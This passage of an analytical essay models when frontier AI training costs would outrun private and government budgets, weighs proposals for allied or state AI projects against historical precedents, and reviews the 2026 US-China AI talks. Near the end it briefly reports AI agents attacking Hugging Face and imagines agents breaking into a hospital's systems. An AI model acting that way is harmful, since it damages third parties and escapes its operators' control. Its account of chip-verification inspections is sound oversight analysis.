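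Nvidia also helps with its own money. It agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November offering, and it is backing Meta's plan to raise up to $95 billion, along with Broadcom and AMD. Critics call such deals circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has yet paid for any AI.

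These deals bring forward money that customers may pay later, so they help as long as demand keeps growing. If demand fell, a supplier would lose sales just as lenders called on its guarantees. Ordinary borrowing is also rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest companies' capital expenditure could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available for it.

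### When costs would overtake the money

If costs and money each grow at a steady rate, the time until they meet follows from four numbers:

years to the threshold = ln(money available ÷ present cost) ÷ ln(cost growth ÷ growth of money available)

The first logarithm measures how far apart cost and money are today, and the second how quickly the gap closes. (The ln button on a calculator gives the natural logarithm.)

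Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion and investors would pay up to $100 billion for one. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and the investors' limit grows by a factor of 1.3, costs would reach the limit in about 7.5 years (ln 100 ÷ ln(2.4/1.3), or 4.61 ÷ 0.61). If the limit stayed at $100 billion, costs would reach it in about 5.3 years, because each tenfold rise takes about 2.6 years. If the limit also grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, costs would never reach it.

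The published figures lead to very different answers depending on what they are used to measure. In most rows of this table, the money available is the cash that the four big companies earn from their operations. That was about $660 billion a year in 2026, growing 24% a year.

| Cost counted | Cost and yearly growth | Money and yearly growth | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1 billion, 2.4 times | $660 billion, 1.24 times | 9.8 |
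| Final training run | $1 billion, 2.4 times | $730 billion of capital expenditure, 1.93 times | 30 |
| All the hardware for that run | $26 billion, 2.5 times | $660 billion, 1.24 times | 4.6 |
| One developer's training and research computing | $12 billion a year, 2.4 times | $660 billion, 1.24 times | 6.1 |
| The same, at Anthropic's recent pace | $12 billion a year, 4.9 times | $660 billion, 1.24 times | 2.9 |

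The hardware figure is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 ($800 million in 2023), extended at the growth rate the study found for hardware purchases. The $12 billion is double Anthropic's half-year figure.

The estimates range from three years to 30, and none is absurd. The 30-year estimate is probably the least realistic, since capital expenditure can't keep nearly doubling each year while income grows by 25%. The three-year estimate assumes that a company can keep multiplying its research computing by five, which is almost as unlikely. Even in the first row, Epoch's confidence interval for cost growth turns the estimate of 9.8 years into a range of 7.6 to 13.6 years.

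Four competing companies also wouldn't put all their cash into one model. If investors would spend only a tenth of that cash, the first answer falls from 9.8 years to 6.3. A tenfold error in the amount of money therefore changes the answer less than a modest error in its growth rate.

The formula also treats cost as outside developers' control, but they can choose not to train a model that costs 2.4 times as much as the last one. If investors refused to pay, companies would probably train cheaper models and the trend would end, much as Lennart Heim expected. A government could then let progress slow or pay to maintain the old pace. It would have less reason to pay if it thought its rival had also run out of private money.

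### What governments could afford

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme are the usual measures of what a rich country can spend on technology. At today's prices, the Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion (about $2 billion at the time) and Apollo cost roughly $300 billion. But the economy was much smaller then, so these figures understate the effort. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) compares shares of GDP instead. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA's budget reached about 0.8% at the height of Apollo. The same shares of GDP today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

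Private companies are already spending at a higher rate than the United States did on its most famous public projects. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP, roughly three times NASA's share at its peak, though some of it will be spent abroad. The US defence budget is larger, at about $1 trillion a year, but it also covers soldiers, ships and aircraft.

In the same Epoch article, Berg and Ho considered a government that spends $244 billion a year for three years and puts the country's AI chips into a single project. They estimated that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, about two years ahead of the existing trend. They calculated the available computing power in two ways and got similar totals. The first calculation started from the budget, set aside a fifth for things other than hardware,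 and assumed that chips would do 30% more per dollar each year. The second used Nvidia's sales to add up the chips that American companies would own even without the project, which came to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023.

That agreement means that companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as an Apollo-sized budget could, but had no reason to put it all in one place. Berg and Ho think that pooling existing computers under one organisation, without much other help, would bring progress forward by about a year. So even a very ambitious American project might contribute more by making rival companies share their computers than by providing money.

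Their date now looks too early, since no such project had begun by late 2026. They admit that they left out political obstacles, the effect of such large purchases on chip prices, and the time engineers need for test runs before attempting a large one. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for starting such a project, could cut off the supply of chips.

If the trend continued, public money would soon fall short too. If a frontier run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and the economy grows 4% a year in cash terms, a single run would cost as much as an Apollo-sized annual budget by around 2033. About a year and a half later, it would cost as much as the whole defence budget. The four companies' combined cash would cover a single run for longer, until late 2036, when one would cost about $5.5 trillion, more than a tenth of American GDP.

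Slow growth in training costs is therefore unlikely to move frontier AI into projects funded by the American government. If the companies could put all their cash into one model, they could keep paying for about three years longer than a government spending at the level of the Apollo program. If they could spend only a tenth of their cash, the government could keep paying for a few months longer than they could. The government could be the only possible funder for longer if private money suddenly disappeared while it could still afford the costs.

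### What would bring the threshold nearer

Private money could disappear that fast if investment collapsed. There were signs of strain in autumn 2026, when shares in AI and technology companies fell worldwide as investors began to doubt that debt-funded data centres would pay off quickly (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). Companies that have promised to pay for computing years ahead can't cut that spending in a bad year, which makes bankruptcy more likely.

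At the growth rates in the first row of the table, a 90% fall in available money would bring the threshold about three and a half years closer. But a crash would also leave a lot of hardware for a government or a surviving company to buy at low prices, so the cost of a frontier model might fall as well. After the railway and telephone-cable booms, new owners kept using the tracks and cables that had ruined the original investors. Chips lose value much faster than tracks, so the savings would not last.

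Copying could have the same effect more slowly, by making each new model less profitable. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month, after running costs, until a rival offers something just as good for much less. With an eight-month lead, the model earns $12 billion and recovers its development cost. If the lead shrinks to four months, it earns only $6 billion, and no sensible investor would fund it, even though customers would be better off. Distillation, which American companies accuse Chinese companies of using, could shorten leads.

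The best-documented accounts so far show little sign that cheap competitors are reducing developers' margins. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the fees cloud companies charge for selling its models. Cheap Chinese models were available throughout this period. But one successful company doesn't show that every developer can earn such margins, and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, which helps keep prices up.

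Shortages of electricity and suitable land are different, because money can't always solve them quickly. Berg and Ho's project would need 7.4 gigawatts, about 30% more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants to supply it would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips, but very large power plants have usually taken about five years to build. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

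High electricity prices would hardly change the cost of developing a model. If electricity makes up 6% of that cost, the top of Epoch's range, tripling the price of electricity adds 12% to the total. Costs usually grow that much in less than two months. Delays in getting power are the larger problem. The US government could shorten them with permits and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put some orders ahead of others. Companies short of power would therefore need the government's authority more than its money. A shortage could even postpone the threshold, because companies can't spend money on computers they have no way to run.

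### What would push it away

Rising revenue is the most direct way to postpone the threshold, because it increases what investors will pay. If Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 45% continued for a year, its revenue would multiply by 4.4, well above the growth in training costs. That pace can't last, because two years of it would take the company from $67 billion a year to $1.3 trillion, more than any company has ever earned. Once revenue growth falls below 2.4 times a year, costs will grow faster than revenue, and how long the threshold is postponed will depend on how large the industry has become by then.

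Epoch's growth rate already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so they help less than they seem to. The cost of frontier runs grew 2.4 times a year even though a dollar bought about 38% more computing each year. Cheaper chips would slow that growth only if computing per dollar improved faster than it has. If a dollar bought twice as much computing each year and developers increased their computing no faster than before, costs would grow about 1.7 times a year, and the 9.8 years in the first row of the table would become about 22.

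Developers have usually chosen to use more computing instead. They have done the same with better algorithms, which let them reach a given level of performance with less computation. In another study, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023, Epoch estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Together with cheaper chips, that would cut the cost of matching an existing model by almost three-quarters a year.

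Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion today. If both trends continue, these would be the costs of matching that model and of training a new frontier model in later years:

| | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's model | $1 billion | $256 million | $66 million | $17 million |
| Training the newest frontier model | $1 billion | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $13.8 billion |

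AI can therefore be getting both cheaper and more expensive, depending on what is measured. The first row shows a fixed level of ability becoming cheaper to reach. In the second row, ability rises every year because developers spend more and get more for each dollar. Efficiency makes a larger model a better purchase, much as a cheaper building method can lead a city to build taller towers instead of spending less.

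Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. The company says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Meanwhile, its spending on training and research had grown almost fivefold in a year. Competition helps explain why it did not keep the savings. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own improvement.

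Better algorithms will postpone the threshold only if developers decide that the next model isn't worth the extra money. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that spending and computing can keep growing at their recent pace until 2030. According to the report, the most likely reasons for a change in that pace are investors losing confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of the research.

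For governments outside the race, the row of falling costs may matter more than the row of rising ones. On these trends, a country content to stay three years behind would pay about $17 million for the final training run instead of $13.8 billion. It would still need engineers, experiments and computers to run the model, which would cost far more than $17 million. But protecting itself against losing access to foreign models would cost less each year, even as frontier models became harder for it to afford.

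## Whether government projects would bring agreement between rivals

If governments took over the cost of frontier AI, the race might become easier to end, because governments can make treaties and would probably run only a few very large projects. But a rival could see such a project as a weapons programme and hurry to match or sabotage it. The history of big science and the 2026 talks between the United States and China provide some evidence about which is more likely.

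### Sharing, inspecting and signing

People who expect public funding to lead to agreement rely on three independent claims: that a huge bill makes countries want to share the cost, that inspectors can watch a few big projects more easily than many small ones, and that governments can sign treaties while companies cannot.

Particle physics is the usual example of countries sharing costs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how accelerators outgrew the budgets of single laboratories, then of universities, then of small European countries, which pooled their money to build CERN. He sees frontier AI following the same path.

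But sharing with a rival means giving up the chance to beat it. Suppose a project costs $300 billion and the winner's advantage is worth $1 trillion. Two rivals that build together save $150 billion each and split the advantage. If they had even chances of winning alone, both would be better off sharing. But a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects $800 billion from racing and only $500 billion from sharing, so it would give up $300 billion to save $150 billion. In general, a country gains from sharing with its rival only if

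half the cost > (its chance of winning − ½) × winner's advantage

In this example, the leader would refuse to share the project unless it cost more than $600 billion. The numbers are only illustrative and leave out the risk of losing control of the AI, which would strengthen the case for a joint project if it were run more carefully than separate ones. An ally that could never win alone gives up almost nothing by joining, so a high cost gives allies a much stronger reason to work together than it gives rivals.

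The claim about inspection has better support. Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. He also counts only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each kind of equipment under nuclear export controls.

Inspectors could also check where chips are, and look for signs of undeclared training, without reading the data on them. In one proposed method, they send a coded request to a chip and time the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip secretly moved 9,000 kilometres away would respond at least 60 milliseconds late. Inspectors could also send these requests to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

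Monitoring only the biggest projects would still miss a lot of AI development. Post-training now takes a large share of developers' computing, and they can probably spread it over several sites more easily than pre-training. And if the cost of matching a given model keeps falling by almost three-quarters a year, a much smaller organisation will be able to afford in a few years an ability that only a government can afford today.

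An AI treaty would have to be made by governments, but they wouldn't need to own or fund the developers. Companies can't sign treaties. If OpenAI and DeepSeek agreed to slow down, neither could send inspectors into the other's country, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Governments already make treaties that cover private industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and each member state must make its companies let them in. An AI treaty would require governments that can control their developers, and the restriction on Fable 5 showed that the US government can do that without paying for the models.

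### Belfield's route from allies to adversaries

Belfield's plan combines public money with diplomacy. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, which would grow in five phases:

1. The United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
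2. The partnership builds a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and trains a frontier model on it, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after the run.
3. If the pilot works, the members buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model. They decide afresh each time, roughly every one or two years.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. Nobody forbids a company to train its own frontier model, but chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a while.
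5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries, above all China.

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with allies and a private contractor. Countries that paid more got more of the work and earlier access, while the United States kept control of the main decisions. Belfield puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of a cluster for the largest training run he expects in 2030. He admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overruns.

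China would not be a member of an allied project. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", because the risk of theft would be too high and the technology has too many military uses. He thinks an allied project could still reassure Beijing more than an American one, because a president could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments and companies had to agree to it. The members would also need to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing it would use, and they could share some of this information with China. Inspections might follow, like those under the START treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons.

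Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. He ranks the national project last, behind private companies, on avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. These rankings are his judgement rather than measurements. If they are right, public funding helps only when several countries provide it, and a purely American project would make agreement harder than it is now.

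The plan's main difficulty is that China would have to trust the same people who were keeping the best chips from it. Belfield accepts that adversaries might feel threatened. In his view, a country that knows it can't win has three choices: accept the other side's dominance, make an agreement, or threaten to use force. His plan depends on China choosing an agreement.

He also hopes access to chips will persuade countries to accept inspection. An international agency would certify each country's AI rules, and only certified countries could import the best chips. That offer may attract Brazil or India more than China, which is building its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, though he thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed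 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Even the first phase looks harder now than it did in 2024. The restriction on Fable 5 gave allies a reason not to depend on Washington. President Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Belfield would put the main cluster in the United States anyway, but he also wants allies to have a real share in the results.

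### Why a state project could alarm a rival

The best-known official proposal for a public AI project came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. No such programme had begun by late 2026, but the comparison spread. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

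Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, thinks comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use, whereas most of the harm from an AI model comes after a company's chief executive releases it to the public, when other people misuse it. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person too much responsibility.

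That warning applies to public projects as well. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, so moving decisions about AI from five or six company heads to the White House could leave fewer people in charge. A foreign government would then have to worry about the intentions of one leader, who could be replaced at the next election.

The original Manhattan Project was also a poor basis for trust. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, which learned a great deal from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies. Soviet leaders therefore knew enough to be alarmed and had received no reassurance.

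Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to gaining control through superintelligence. A state might start by spying, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally attack power plants or data centres.

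Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. No country would try to win outright, because it would expect the others to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for AI partly because satellites could easily spot such a large site, which would be an obvious target. *The Manhattan Trap* warns of a similar danger.

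The visibility of a huge new data centre would help saboteurs as well as inspectors. It matters a great deal whether the two countries have an agreement before the centre is built. Under an agreement, Beijing could ask to inspect it; otherwise, Beijing would have to guess what was happening inside and choose between attacking and waiting.

Sabotage may also be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everybody would notice, while a saboteur has to act before the feared system exists. There may be no clear point at which a training run becomes too dangerous to allow, and each side could set a different limit. An attack on a data centre might also look like the start of a war.

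Private projects can also cause alarm. The Chinese reactions to Mythos and to Amodei's essay suggest that Beijing already assumes Washington can use what American companies build. Public ownership would remove any remaining doubt, but it might add less to Chinese fears than it would if Beijing thought these companies were independent.

### How players in an exercise reacted

RAND has tested how people might respond to news of a rival's public project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior American officials who had to advise the president on a response. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

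They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have passed a threshold for AGI and wanted direct support from the US government. They had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim, and many wanted the government to be able to judge such things itself.

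Players often recommended investing more and relaxing energy rules so that American companies could move faster. Some of their ideas would cost little, such as letting companies train on sensitive or even classified data.

Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to skip its normal procedures.

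In the formal models, these same beliefs determine whether a country faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. News of a Chinese state project did not settle the argument. The players who wanted an understanding with China sought it for human security, not to save money. This is unsurprising, because $200 billion is less than a third of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

Everyone played the American side, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would have responded to an offer. It also started with a hostile surprise, and people might have reacted differently if China had announced its project openly and invited foreign scientists to visit.

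### Five projects from the past

Rival countries have sometimes built expensive things together. Four big science projects and one failed plan for nuclear control show how much the results of such attempts can vary.

| Project | Cost | Partners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | No agreed budget | An American offer to all UN members, including the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949 |
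| CERN (1954) | More than 1 billion Swiss francs a year today | 12 European countries at first, about 25 now | A series of successful accelerators |
| Superconducting Super Collider (1980s–1993) | More than $11 billion by the final estimates | The United States, with little foreign money | Congress cancelled it |
| International Space Station (agreement in 1998) | More than $100 billion | The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada | Crews have lived on it since 2000 |
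| ITER, a fusion reactor in France (agreement in 2006) | Roughly €20 billion or more | The EU, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea | Unfinished, with full fusion experiments due in 2039 |

High costs gave CERN's members a good reason to work together, but most of them were already friendly. They also wanted to rebuild European science after the war and stop physicists from leaving for America. The Soviet Union and its allies faced the same high costs, but they set up their own laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. Scientists from the two sides later worked together. CERN's founding convention made this easier because it rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, even though particle physics was still as expensive as before.

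In June 1993, the US House of Representatives voted on the space station and the Super Collider within two days. It saved the station by a single vote and rejected the collider by a wide margin. The station already had agreements with Europe, Japan and Canada, while the collider's supporters had planned an American machine and sought foreign money only later. Foreign partners probably made the station harder to cancel, but many other things could have changed a one-vote result, including the number of states with jobs at stake.

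Russia joined the space station later that year. President Reagan had approved it in 1984 as a project for America and its allies, and Washington invited Russia only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Russians had long experience of living in orbit and needed money. American officials also hoped that the work would stop Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. Money and security fears both mattered, but they had not brought the two countries together during the Cold War.

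China's exclusion from the International Space Station supports the same conclusion. The station was extremely expensive, and another wealthy partner could have helped pay for it. But a law Congress passed in 2011 bars NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval. China built its own space station instead and finished it in 2022.

ITER is the most hopeful case, because it includes the United States, Russia and China. It grew out of Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 meeting in Geneva, when relations were only beginning to improve. But fusion power was decades from being useful, and governments had stopped treating this kind of research as secret in the 1950s. The high cost also led the United States to leave in the late 1990s, when Congress refused to keep paying. It returned in 2003, after the other partners had designed a smaller reactor.

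Sharing the work also made ITER harder to build. Members contribute mostly by making parts, since each wants its own companies to learn how to make them, and engineers must then fit together components from several continents. The partners originally hoped to start the machine in 2016. A frontier AI project run this way could be obsolete before it began operating, though people who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome the delay.

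The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent to AI in its stakes. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. It would inspect every country and punish cheats, and no country could use its UN veto to stop this. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

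The United States and the Soviet Union both had good reason to fear nuclear war, but the Americans already had the bomb and the Soviets were determined to get it. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States and China could reach a similar deadlock over AI today if Washington demanded inspections while keeping its lead and Beijing refused them until it had caught up.

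Fear led to better results in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. They set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow that June, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

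In these cases, high cost encouraged countries to share projects once they were on good terms, but it did not make rivals trust each other. Fear led rivals to agree on limits and communicate rather than build things together, and it mostly did so where cheating was easy to detect. Belfield warns that CERN, ITER and the space station had little military value compared with frontier AI. A joint AI project between the United States and China would therefore need a much better political relationship than these science projects did.

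### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. But in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and easy to make, since neither country had said it wanted to give up that control.

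Talks resumed under President Trump as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries had discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations that September. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks.

Before Xi visited Washington that month, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi told him the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*.

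The United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are almost identical, though the Trump administration's version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident, so officials could later disagree about which events they have to report.

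The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, justified the channel by saying that most governments have no department for AI, so nobody would know whom to call in an emergency. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that he compared the channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. Greer also ruled out bargaining over the best chips, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology".

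On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Unlike a telephone line, such an exchange could affect how companies work. Later that month, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

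Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as very friendly, with a brief hug at the airport.

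The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. This rule would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear promise if both armies followed it. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the rule. China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

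It also isn't clear what the rule would require. It might let a commander approve a whole operation in which AI chooses hundreds of targets, or it might require a commander to approve each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very difficult because the same drone can fly with or without a person making the decisions, and an outside observer may see no difference.

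Trump seemed to contradict himself on AI regulation that week. At the summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position. The next day in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". The two positions can be compatible, since a president may dislike international regulators but accept a private bargain with one rival. He gave no details of the guardrails, so it is too early to count them as an agreement.

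The administration hasn't given up the race. Bessent said American laboratories were "our shield" against foreign AI and had to keep a substantial lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He saw no conflict between this and the promise about military decisions, and there may not be one, since two countries can both keep humans in charge of their weapons while competing to build better models.

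The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but neither government seems to have announced any results. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up most of their time, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

After the Shenzhen meeting, China also issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Egyptian site Elbalad News. The statement called for continued talks about export controls. China wants Dutch chipmaking machines, which gave it another reason to seek Dutch goodwill.

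### What brought the two sides together

Cost doesn't seem to have played any part in these steps. In their public explanations, officials talked about accidents, misunderstandings, cyberattacks and weapons, not about sharing the cost of AI. American policy has raised China's costs by restricting its access to chips. The talks also took place while private investors were still paying for nearly all American frontier models, so governments did not need to own or fund AI projects to negotiate about them.

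Incidents probably mattered more. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before the countries agreed to set up the incident channel. In November, Trump announced the joint guardrails after technology failures in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing suggests a connection, but none of the officials said that a particular incident had changed their minds.

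Better relations were at least as important. The first AI discussion of 2026 was part of trade talks that both leaders wanted to succeed, and they could announce something on AI when they could not agree on chips. This resembles the space station more than the Baruch Plan, because relations improved first. So the AI talks could also collapse over something unrelated, such as tariffs or Taiwan.

The two countries have not agreed to limit the size of a training run, admit inspectors or delay a model, so neither has had to give up anything valuable so far. Using the incident channel could require that, though. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government would have to decide within hours how much to tell the Chinese government. The details that would help the hospital stop the attack might also help a Chinese laboratory copy the model.
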